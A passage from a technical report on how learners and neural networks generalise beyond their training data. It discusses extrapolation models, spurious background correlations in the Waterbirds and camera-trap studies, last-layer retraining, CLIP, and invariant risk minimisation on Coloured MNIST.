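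The best match came from a hybrid, the extrapolation-association model (EXAM). It stores associations between inputs and answers as the associative model does, but uses them differently. Given a new input $x$, it retrieves the most similar trained input $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$, along with the neighbours on either side, and computes

$$\hat{y} = y_i + \frac{y_{i+1} - y_{i-1}}{x_{i+1} - x_{i-1}}\,(x - x_i)$$

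At the edge of the range, where one neighbour is missing, $x_i$ takes its place. For students who trained on eight amounts, the two highest were 64 and 69.5, with answers of 194 and 178. If EXAM had learned these answers perfectly, it would answer about 118 for a bar of 90. Other evidence also fits a preference for straight lines. Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues report in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs* that people's first answers usually correlate best with a straight line, even when the function they are learning is curved.

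One weakness of EXAM is that it predicts guesses that are too low for the straight line only if people have not fully learned the ends of the range. It also fitted the low side of that line less well. DeLosh and colleagues suggest that individuals differ because some apply the slope only occasionally. This would explain why some people extrapolate too little, but not how others followed the parabola, because a straight extension cannot curve. EXAM computes the slope only when a new input arrives, which fits the idea that people abstract because they need to extrapolate. But DeLosh and colleagues note that a model that learns slopes during training makes essentially the same predictions, so the experiment does not show when people abstract.

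### Why many networks continue in a straight line

Many neural networks extrapolate in a similar way for a different reason. Their units often use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. Adding up such units gives a function made of straight pieces. Inside the training range, many short pieces can approximate a curve, but outside it there is no data to determine where the function should bend.

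Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how quickly this happens for an idealised network with two layers, unlimited width and very small training steps. Let $v$ be any direction from the origin and $t$ the distance travelled along it. As $t$ grows,

$$f\big((t + h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h$$

so each further step of size $h$ changes the answer by the same amount. The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction, and the remaining deviation shrinks roughly as $1/t$. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the predictions almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. The networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. A ReLU network trained on the parabola of the bar task would therefore answer close to 110 for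 a bar of 90 if it continued the slope at the edge.

When the true function is linear, extrapolating in a straight line can be correct, but only if the training data varies in enough directions. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network recovers a linear function everywhere if its training inputs surround the origin and are numerous enough. Errors were much larger when one input dimension stayed constant in training or when some dimensions took only negative values. Xu and colleagues connect this to spurious correlations, such as camels appearing only in deserts. Some combinations of features are then missing from the training data, and the network may extrapolate wrongly in those directions. A network that ignores the background no longer needs data in those directions, but it still depends on the trained range of the intended feature.

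A different representation of the intended feature can also help. In the bar task, suppose the network receives $u = (x - 50)^2$ instead of $x$. The function becomes $y = 210 - u/12$, which is a straight line. A bar of 90 gives $u = 1{,}600$, which is still outside the training range of 0 to 400. But a network that extrapolates linearly now predicts about 77, which is correct because the true relation is also linear in $u$.

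Xu and colleagues tested this idea on the motion of several objects under gravity. The network had to predict each object's next velocity from the masses, positions and velocities of all of them, and did poorly when masses or distances went beyond the training range. The researchers then gave it, for each pair of objects $u$ and $v$, the quantity

$$\frac{m_v\,(x_v - x_u)}{\lVert x_u - x_v \rVert^3}$$

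where $m$ is mass and $x$ is position. This adds no information, because the network could have computed it from the original inputs. But the remaining task was now nearly linear, and extrapolation improved. The change helped much less inside the training range, where the network could approximate the curved relation anyway. Building a suitable operation into the network also works. To find shortest paths, for example, a network that takes a minimum over neighbouring points extrapolates better than one that takes a sum, because the standard algorithm adds distances and then takes the minimum. In both cases, somebody had to know a good deal about the solution in advance. Xu and colleagues include the normalisation that Webb and colleagues used for visual analogies among such changes of representation.

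### Falling back on a constant

Networks that process images or text often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that their predictions move towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best answer the network could give without looking at the input:

$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

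where $L$ is the training loss and the $y_i$ are the correct training answers. For squared error this is the average answer, and for ordinary classification it is the frequency of each class. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, three loss functions and two main types of network, though not for inputs designed to fool the network.

Kang and colleagues traced the effect through the layers. Training inputs produce representations that lie mostly in a few directions, and the next layer's weights respond to those directions. Unfamiliar inputs produce representations that fit the weights less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mainly from the constants added at each layer, which together give roughly the answer $f^{*}$. In networks that also predicted their own uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty was higher for less familiar inputs, so the effect is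 not simply that all outputs become smaller.

In the bar task, with training amounts spread evenly from 30 to 70, the average answer would be about 199. For a bar of 90, always giving that average is worse than copying the answer from the nearest training example. But a constant answer can be useful if it is a cautious one. In one test, a network gained 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same label scores −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best constant choice. Networks trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became noisier, while ordinary classifiers almost never did.

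The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of novelty. Xu and colleagues move further and further along a fixed direction, so the input grows without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly rotate images, add noise or change their style, which can make an input unfamiliar without making it large, and their theoretical analysis limits the size of the input. They acknowledge that they cannot yet say exactly when a network will revert to the constant.

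### Must the representation be exact?

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from such failures, claiming that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation has the same structure as the mechanism that generated the data. A formula for $x^2$ meets this standard, but a network fitted to samples of $x^2$ does not, however small its training error. A ReLU network can meet it for $|x|$, which consists of two straight pieces, and extrapolates the function with almost no error if the training range includes the corner. The data must also reveal the whole mechanism, so a network that could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth cannot continue the pattern correctly after seeing only three.

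One of their experiments separates context from the intended feature. The correct answer depended only on a point's distance $r$ from the origin, as $1/r^2$, so the point's angle was context. Networks given only $r$, with the angle discarded, had an error of 0.049 on familiar data and 0.046 at new angles, but 4.88 at new distances, where ordinary networks had an error of 2.42. Discarding context thus kept error low in new contexts but did not help with new values of the intended feature.

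Another experiment used the function $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$, with training points at distances between 1 and 2.2. The sine repeats whenever $u = x^2 + y^2$ grows by $2\pi$, so a point outside the trained range of $u$, 1 to 4.84, can have an equivalent inside it. At distance 2.8, $u$ is 7.84, which is equivalent to 1.56, but at the nearer distance of 2.3, $u$ is 5.29, which has no equivalent in the range. By this count, the training data already determined 56.3 per cent of the distant test points. A search through formulas found the correct function and predicted these points almost perfectly, whereas a group of neural networks had an average error of 4.43. A representation that keeps the position within the cycle and discards the number of completed cycles can therefore map distant points into the trained range. But the learner has to discover the cycle, and the search succeeded only because the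 researchers had included the sine among its building blocks. Without it, the search returned a wrong formula.

These results support part of the claim. The criterion is close to true by definition if generalising means agreeing exactly with the true function at any distance from the training data, but it is too strict if generalising means giving useful answers. In the bar task, extending the slope removes two-thirds of the error made by copying, even though a straight line does not have the structure of a parabola. Rocha and colleagues discuss a network that predicts relations between entities it has never seen, although it only approximates the underlying rules. They also say that high accuracy on new data would not refute their criterion, and that only exact agreement that survives a deliberately difficult test would. The criterion is therefore more useful for finding where a network's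 approximations will matter than for predicting how well it will do.

### A bottleneck and unseen dynamics

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, report that a network made useful predictions for systems absent from its training. They simulated systems with a three-dimensional state, such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. A random rotation then spread the three coordinates over ten noisy measurements. The network had to predict the next measurements from the previous ones. It passed them through 500 recurrent units with fixed weights, compressed the units' activity in a trained layer called the bottleneck, and computed its prediction from that layer. Training used three systems in many rotations, and the test added new rotations and three new systems.

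The network fitted the training data without the bottleneck but failed on both new rotations and new systems. Adding the bottleneck let it predict both about equally well. The rotation is context here, so a useful representation has to recover the hidden motion whatever the rotation. The error was lowest when the bottleneck had ten units, the same as the number of measurements, and was higher with narrower bottlenecks. Even with ten units, the activity in the bottleneck lay mostly in a few dimensions, so the network seems to have found a compact description without being forced into three units.

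Rajpal and Goodman connect this success to "causal emergence", which occurs when a summary of a system predicts its own future better than the system's parts do separately. The direction of a flock, for instance, may be easier to predict from its centre than from individual birds. They measure it as

$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_i I(Y_t^i; V_{t+1})$$

where $V_t$ is a three-dimensional summary of the bottleneck at time $t$ and $Y_t^i$ is the state of recurrent unit $i$. During training $\Psi$ first fell and then rose, while the prediction error fell steadily. Networks whose summaries predicted their own future better also made smaller errors. Activity recorded from eight rats learning a maze showed a similar fall and rise, but the recordings did not test generalisation. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether emergence is necessary for generalisation or merely accompanies it.

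The experiment is also a weaker test of coverage than the bar-length experiment. The held-out systems follow new equations, but their measurements may still fall within the range of values seen in training. The network predicts only one step ahead, and a smooth path is nearly straight over a short step. A network could therefore do fairly well by continuing the recent motion, much as EXAM continues a slope, without representing the new system's equations. The network could not run a system forward by feeding its own predictions back in, which would have been a harder test of whether it had learned the dynamics.

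## Animals in unfamiliar places: image backgrounds

Unlike the bar-length display, a wildlife photograph contains a great deal that a learner could usefully discard, because most of it usually shows the place rather than the animal. Biologists often monitor wildlife with camera traps, which stay in one spot and take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. The background hardly changes between pictures from the same camera, so a network can learn to rely on it to identify the species.

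Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how well networks recognise familiar animals in new places. They used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes such as coyotes, bobcats and birds. They used ten locations for training, nine as new test locations, and one to help decide when to stop training. At the ten training locations, they trained the network on images from even-numbered days and tested it on images from odd-numbered days, so the season and vegetation were much the same in both sets. The nine new locations were in the same region and had the same species, but the context was new.

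The researchers trained the network first on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and then on the camera-trap pictures. Its error rate was 19.06 per cent at familiar locations and 41.04 per cent at new ones. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably does not explain the difference. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14 and 19.56 per cent. Cropping halved the gap from about 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the surrounding scenery caused much of it. But the network still made more than twice as many errors in new places, perhaps because lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ, and because some background remains inside the box.

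More training pictures from the same places helped little. In a supplementary experiment with cropped pictures, using all the training images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new locations from 80.6 to 83.4 per cent. Beery and colleagues also tried training the network to hide the location, which aims at invariance of distribution, but saw no improvement. Detecting animals generalised better to new locations than identifying their species. On a standard detection score out of 100, their detectors reached about 77 at familiar locations and 71 at new ones, and about 85 at both when they could use the clearest picture in a sequence.

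Current systems make use of this difference. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a design in which a general detector finds and crops the animal and a regional classifier then names it. According to *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), almost any model will still lose some accuracy at a new site. One model trained in the United States, for example, was only 81.8 per cent accurate on Canadian pictures of the same species. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) describes substantial losses of accuracy even at fixed sites as seasons, habitats and animal populations change.

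### Waterbirds and the worst group

So many things differ between two camera traps that it is hard to isolate the effect of the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a test called Waterbirds in which they controlled the background themselves. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of forests. The network has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In training, 95 per cent of each type appear on the matching background:

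| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A network that used only the background would classify 95 per cent of these pictures correctly, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, alongside the average. The average in this test weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2 per cent of that data, so a network could misclassify all of them and lose only 1.2 percentage points.

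Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, ERM) gave an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 per cent. The network classified all the training pictures correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land, but much of what it learned from those 56 did not generalise to new pictures of waterbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to minimise the error of whichever group was currently worst:

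$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \hat{P}_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x, y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\hat{P}_g$ for the training examples of group $g$ and $\ell$ for the loss. This method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9 per cent. However, it has little to correct when a network fits every training picture, because almost no training error is left in any group. A strong penalty on large weights stopped the network from fitting every picture. With ordinary training, the errors were then concentrated in the rare groups, and worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3 per cent. Group DRO reached 84.6 per cent with the same penalty.

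All four groups in the standard version of Waterbirds occur in training, so the test changes only their proportions and adds no new contexts or combinations. A harder version removes the two rare groups from training, so the test includes combinations the network did not see there. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.9 per cent on the standard version and 46.4 per cent on the harder one.

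Worst-group accuracy depends on which pictures each group contains, as well as how many. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports experiments with networks trained on only part of the Waterbirds data. A random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3 per cent. Raising the share of birds on the wrong background to 18.8 per cent, with pictures still drawn at random within each group, gave 63.7 per cent. But choosing the most difficult pictures in each group, with the same group sizes, gave only 52.2 per cent.

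Newer tests use the same idea with other images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses one called Spawrious, in which the network must tell four dog breeds apart. In one version, nine in ten training pictures of a breed share a background, and the test pairs breeds and backgrounds differently.

### Refitting only the readout

A network could fail on waterbirds on land because its encoder has lost the bird, or because its readout gives too much weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these explanations. They first trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird matched its background 50, 95 or 100 per cent of the time. They then tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on the same kind of birds against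 plain grey:

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Bird matches background 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Without the misleading background, all the networks recognised the birds about equally well. Even the network that had never seen a waterbird on land in this training had features that could identify the bird.

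Kirichenko and colleagues therefore fix the problem by retraining only the readout. They first train the whole network in the ordinary way, then freeze the encoder and discard the readout. From labelled pictures that the network did not train on, they keep all those in the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the others. The frozen encoder turns these pictures into vectors, and they train a new linear readout to classify them. A penalty drives many of the readout's weights to zero, so it uses only some of the features. They repeat the fit with ten different balanced samples and average the weights.

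Replacing the readout while leaving the encoder unchanged raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly above the 91.4 per cent reported for group DRO, which has to train the whole network. The encoder must therefore already have contained enough information about the bird. It also contained information about the background, and the old readout combined the two in a way that failed when they pointed to different labels.

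The old weighting made sense for the training data. Among the training birds on land, there are 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds, so the odds that such a bird is a waterbird are about 1 to 62. Let $b$ be the bird's appearance. If appearance does not depend on the background within each type of bird, then by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird} \mid b, \text{land})}{P(\text{landbird} \mid b, \text{land})} = \frac{P(b \mid \text{waterbird})}{P(b \mid \text{landbird})} \times \frac{56}{3{,}498}$$

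"Waterbird" is therefore the better answer only if the bird's appearance favours it by more than 62 to 1. In a balanced sample the last factor is 1, so any evidence for a waterbird is enough. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which a linear readout can compute by giving the bird and the background separate weights. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

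Refitting also lowered average accuracy from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. This average again reflects the training proportions, in which the background matches the type of bird in 95 per cent of images. In those images, the background can help identify a bird that is hard to see. Whether refitting is worthwhile therefore depends on how often birds will appear in unusual places.

The method also helped with ordinary photographs. For nine broad ImageNet classes, a readout fitted to the original pictures was right 92 per cent of the time when the object was on a black background, but only 86 per cent when it was on a random background from another picture. Refitting the readout on pictures with mixed backgrounds reduced this drop. It also helped when the background was a painting, which the readout had not been fitted on.

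### Does ordinary training learn enough?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) argue in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* that the readout is often the main obstacle. They used DomainBed, a collection of tests in which a network trains on several domains, such as photographs and drawings, and is then tested on an unseen one. After ordinary training, they froze the encoder and fitted a new linear readout on labelled pictures from both the training domains and the test domain. They call this "cheating" because a network in these tests is not supposed to see the test domain, though they used different pictures for the final test.

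The cheating readout beat the best existing methods by about 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually did about as well as a whole network trained on all the domains, though it was about 5 points worse on a few domains. Training on the task must have produced useful features, because the same procedure did not reliably work on the pretrained encoder before that training. This answers the possible objection that an encoder with thousands of features will always offer some combination that works.

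This result shows that a good readout exists, but finding it required labels from the new domain. The result also does not hold everywhere. On Galstyan and colleagues' tissue images, the encoder was the main weakness of the better models. They trained those networks from scratch, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues started from pretrained ones, which may explain part of the difference.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also object to methods such as invariant risk minimisation, which discard features whose relation to the answer varies between domains. Such features may still be useful once the learner has corrected for the variation. Suppose a feature predicts the answer in every domain but has twice the range in drawings that it has in photographs. An invariant method might drop the feature, but dividing it by its usual range in each domain would make it comparable. Their own method does this for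 all features together:

$$\tilde{z} = \Sigma_e^{-1/2}(z - \mu_e)$$

where $\mu_e$ is the average representation in domain $e$ and $\Sigma_e$ describes how the features vary and covary there. For a new domain without data, the method uses the average correction from the training domains and a readout that the domain averages do not influence. This raised accuracy by about three points in each domain of Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles, but brought little or nothing on some other tests. Most of the advantage of the cheating readout therefore remains out of reach for a learner without labels from the new domain.

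### What refitting cannot repair

Last-layer retraining needs pictures in which the background does not predict the answer, such as waterbirds on land, and somebody has to collect them and label both the bird and the background. If every available waterbird is on water, nothing in the data determines whether a new readout should use the bird or the background, even when the encoder has kept both. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem with vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together. An additional stage of training first makes the representation insensitive to backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy then stays above 90 per cent even on the version of Waterbirds without the rare groups, almost as high as on the standard version.

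Sometimes the encoder never learns the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and an image from a harder pair of classes in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the bottom class in training, networks relied completely on the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. A new readout could still recover the bottom class from the frozen encoder when the classes were 7 and 9 or coat and dress, but could not recover it well when they were car and truck. With mismatches in only 1 per cent of the training pictures, though, the encoder learned the cars and trucks almost as well as it could have without the digits.

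Even when the encoder has learned a feature, refitting the readout may not make the network rely on it as much as full training would. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and one such network classified by shape in 21.4 per cent of these cases. Refitting its readout on pictures with altered textures raised this share to 34.0 per cent. Training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4 per cent but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0 to 60.3 per cent.

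### The case for keeping more features

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, explain why training on one distribution can leave useful features out. Let $\Phi$ be the set of features in a representation. The lowest average loss that a linear readout can achieve with them on data from a distribution $P$ is

$$C_P^*(\Phi) = \min_w \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\big[\ell(w^\top \Phi(x), y)\big]$$

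A further feature $\varphi$ is redundant if adding it does not lower this loss. But a feature that is redundant for $P$ may be useful for a new distribution $Q$. For example, if webbed feet identified every waterbird in training, the shape of the bill would add nothing, but the model would need it for pictures in which water covers the feet. Minimising the training loss does not preserve the bill feature, and common techniques that shrink unnecessary weights may remove it.

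Zhang and Bottou trained a network on small photographs in ten classes, with and without a slight penalty on large weights. The penalty raised accuracy on these classes from 91.4 to 94.9 per cent. But when they froze the encoder and fitted a new readout for a hundred other classes, the network trained with the penalty reached only 29.2 per cent, compared with 49.7 per cent without it. When they trained on the hundred classes and transferred to the ten, the penalty lowered accuracy by only about three points, perhaps because the network had to learn more features for the harder task.

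They also trained ten networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting conditions, and joined their representations into one long vector. A readout on this vector scored 78.4 per cent on ImageNet, against 75.6 for a single network, and 49.7 per cent against 37.9 on a collection of plant and animal photographs. A single network with more parameters than the ten together reached only 38.7 per cent on the photographs, so size does not explain the gain. The ten networks did about equally well on ImageNet but had learned different features.

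These experiments mostly test whether a representation retains what a new task needs, and the readout always had labelled examples of that task. They do not show that a richer representation would help a network recognise the same species in a new place without new labels. Extra features also give the readout more opportunities to rely on a spurious correlation. However, the bound of Aaronson and colleagues implies that choosing among more features takes few additional examples. It is therefore reasonable to keep many features in the encoder and let a readout choose a few, provided the readout's training data can show which features are misleading.

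### When the unusual pictures were in the training data

Training on very large collections from the web is another way to obtain rich features. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from pictures and their captions. It can classify a picture without a newly trained readout by comparing it with a short description of each class. CLIP does much better than networks trained on ImageNet at recognising objects in sketches, paintings and other unusual styles. This might be because it learned to disregard style, or because its training data contained very similar pictures.

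Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing the vectors a CLIP encoder assigned to them. Accuracy was about 35 per cent on sketches with no close counterpart in the web data and up to 69 per cent on those with near-duplicates. This correlation alone does not show that the similar pictures caused the higher accuracy, since common and simple objects might be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web.

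The researchers therefore removed pictures from the web data and retrained CLIP from scratch. They found the ImageNet picture most similar to each test sketch and deleted every web picture that was more similar to that sketch, so the remaining web data was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. The same procedure for a test with paintings, toys and other renditions of objects lowered accuracy from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent. Based on the results of networks trained only on ImageNet, one would expect a model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs to score about 14 per cent on the sketches. Close matches thus explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

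But the deletion left many other sketches in the training data. Even if CLIP was no longer trained on a dog drawn like one in the test, it could still learn from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point this out and do not claim to have measured performance on an unseen style. In this report's terms, they removed close matches and perhaps some combinations of object and style, but not the context.

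*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP on a web collection restricted to natural photographs. At every collection size tested, these models did much worse on renditions than models trained on the same number of images with renditions included. Renditions made up an estimated 8 to 14 per cent of a random sample of the web data. Much of CLIP's apparent success with new styles therefore depends on those styles being in its training data, even if each object did not have to appear in each style.

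The same problem applies to the Waterbirds results. Kirichenko and colleagues used encoders pretrained on ImageNet, and vision-language models are trained on even broader collections. Such data may well include ducks on grass and songbirds by a lake. Even when every waterbird in the Waterbirds training set is on water, the encoder may already have encountered waterbirds on land in pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained similar results on other datasets without pretraining, so an encoder can keep the intended feature without it. To test whether a pretrained encoder can handle a truly new background, researchers would also need to control its pretraining data.

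## Coloured digits: training a network to ignore what varies

With pretrained encoders and real photographs, it is hard to know which contexts a network was trained on. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoided this problem with a task in which they set every link between context and answer. The task, Coloured MNIST, is based on MNIST, a standard set of grey handwritten digits. The network classifies each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but a random quarter of the labels are wrong. Each digit is coloured red or green, and in training the colour tends to match the label, even when the label is wrong. Red goes with "high" and green with "low" 90 per cent of the time in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other. In the test environment the link is reversed, and colour and label match this way only 10 per cent of the time.

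A network could follow either of two simple rules, with these accuracies:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Go by shape | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Colour predicts the label correctly 85 per cent of the time on average in training, so a method that only minimises training error should learn to rely on it. The wrong labels are essential because, without them, the shape rule would be right every time and ordinary training (ERM) could minimise error by learning that rule instead.

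The difference between the two training environments is the clue that colour is unreliable. Suppose a digit looks high but is green. In the first environment, the colour favours "low" by 9 to 1 and the shape favours "high" by 3 to 1, so the odds are 3 to 1 that the label is "low". In the second environment those odds are only 4 to 3, and in the test environment they are 1 to 27. The shape alone favours "high" by 3 to 1 in all three. ERM cannot use this clue because it pools the data from the two training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers often destroy such information on purpose. The makers of MNIST, for example, shuffled digits from different groups of writers so that the training and test sets would be alike.

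### The IRM objective

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims for invariance of relation, with one readout that is the best possible in every training environment. With $\Phi$ for the encoder, $w$ for the readout and $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

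The sum rewards accurate answers, as in ERM. The constraint requires that no other readout $\bar w$ does better on the same representation in any single environment. A representation that contains colour violates the constraint, because the best readout in the first environment gives colour more weight than the best readout in the second.

Solving this exactly is hard, since every candidate encoder requires a new search for the best readout in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, called IRMv1. The encoder outputs a single number, which already serves as the answer, and the readout only multiplies it by $w$, which stays fixed at 1:

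$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The first term is again the ordinary training loss. The gradient in the second term measures how quickly the loss in environment $e$ would change if the outputs were scaled up or down from their current size. It is zero when 1 is the best multiplier for that environment. The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives plain ERM.

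To see how the penalty works on coloured digits, let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The best colour rule for the pooled data outputs 0.7 for red and −0.7 for green. The ideal output size is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so the gradients are −0.07 and +0.07, and the penalty is the sum of their squares, 0.0098. A shape rule that outputs 0.5 or −0.5 has the ideal size in both environments, so its penalty is zero. Its total loss over the two environments is 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the colour rule, so the shape rule has the lower IRMv1 objective only if $\lambda$ is above about 24.

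Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies for small networks trained on the task:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75 | 75 |

The network trained with ERM relied mostly on colour. Since no rule that uses only the digit and its colour can exceed 85 per cent in training, the network had presumably also memorised some of the wrong labels. IRM scored about 17 points lower than ERM in training but about 50 points higher in the test, within about six points of a network trained without colour.

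However, this comparison favoured IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and chose those that worked best when the test environment was taken into account, but chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues instead compared the whole range of results from random settings, using squared error. IRM still clearly beat ERM in the test environment, but choosing a network by its training objective would have meant picking one that did notably worse there than always answering zero.

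*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), by another group, reports less success with IRM. It used the original code on variants of the task with two colours per label. One variant had four environments, each with a fixed colour per label, and another had two environments that mixed the colours 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM in either, while a network that saw only grey digits worked perfectly. This would be expected if the two labels never shared a colour, because colour would then identify the label equally well in every environment and the training data would not show that it was context.

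### Making contexts indistinguishable

An alternative is to train the encoder so that its representations have the same distribution in every domain. The best-known method trains a second network to predict an input's domain from its representation, and trains the encoder to make those predictions less accurate.

This approach does not address the problem in Coloured MNIST, because roughly half the digits are red in both training environments. If the encoder kept only colour, the second network could not distinguish the environments, and a readout from that representation would be right only 10 per cent of the time in the test. Matching the representations separately for each label would help, because red is more common among "high" digits in the first environment than in the second. Arjovsky and colleagues say that this could in principle solve the task as well as IRM does, but that it would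 fail if the mix of digits also changed between environments.

The theoretical case for matching rests on a bound that Zhao and colleagues and Arjovsky and colleagues both discuss. Leaving out the terms for limited data, it has the form

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}} + \text{distance} + \varepsilon^{*}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ are the error rates in the two domains, the distance is between their distributions of representations, and $\varepsilon^{*}$ is the lowest total error that any single readout could achieve on both. Training can reduce the first two terms on the right, and researchers often treated the third as a constant. But the third term also depends on the encoder. In the earlier example on the number line, one rule was right in both domains, so $\varepsilon^{*}$ was 0 before the encoder aligned them. Afterwards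 it was 1, the highest value that still allows a readout to be no worse than guessing on average.

When classes occur at different rates, perfect matching guarantees errors, as in the earlier example where squares made up 90 per cent of the red shapes but only 10 per cent of the blue ones. In general, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of one class in two contexts, and let $q$ be how often a readout names that class, which perfect matching makes the same in both. The error rate in each context is at least the difference between $q$ and the share of the class there, so

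$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \ge |q - p_1| + |q - p_2| \ge |p_1 - p_2|$$

Zhao and colleagues prove an information-theoretic version that also covers imperfect matching. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates the result that, when class rates differ, better alignment worsens the joint error for any algorithm.

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which a class makes up half of one environment and nine-tenths of the other, and nothing else differs. A classifier trained on the first environment alone would work in the second. But if the encoder also has to match the two distributions, a classifier that is perfect in the first can be right at most 60 per cent of the time in the second. (Arjovsky and colleagues put the limit at 20 per cent, which seems to be a slip.) Class rates often differ in practice, as with animals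 at different camera traps or diseases in different hospitals. IRM doesn't require the distributions to match, so this bound doesn't apply to it.

### One equation per environment

IRM can also fail when there are too few training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses data with invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. The learner observes a mixture of both and has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. If the mixture is linear and there are $d_e$ environmental features, solving the exact IRM objective gives the best invariant rule when $E > d_e$, but a rule that relies on environmental features when $E \le d_e$.

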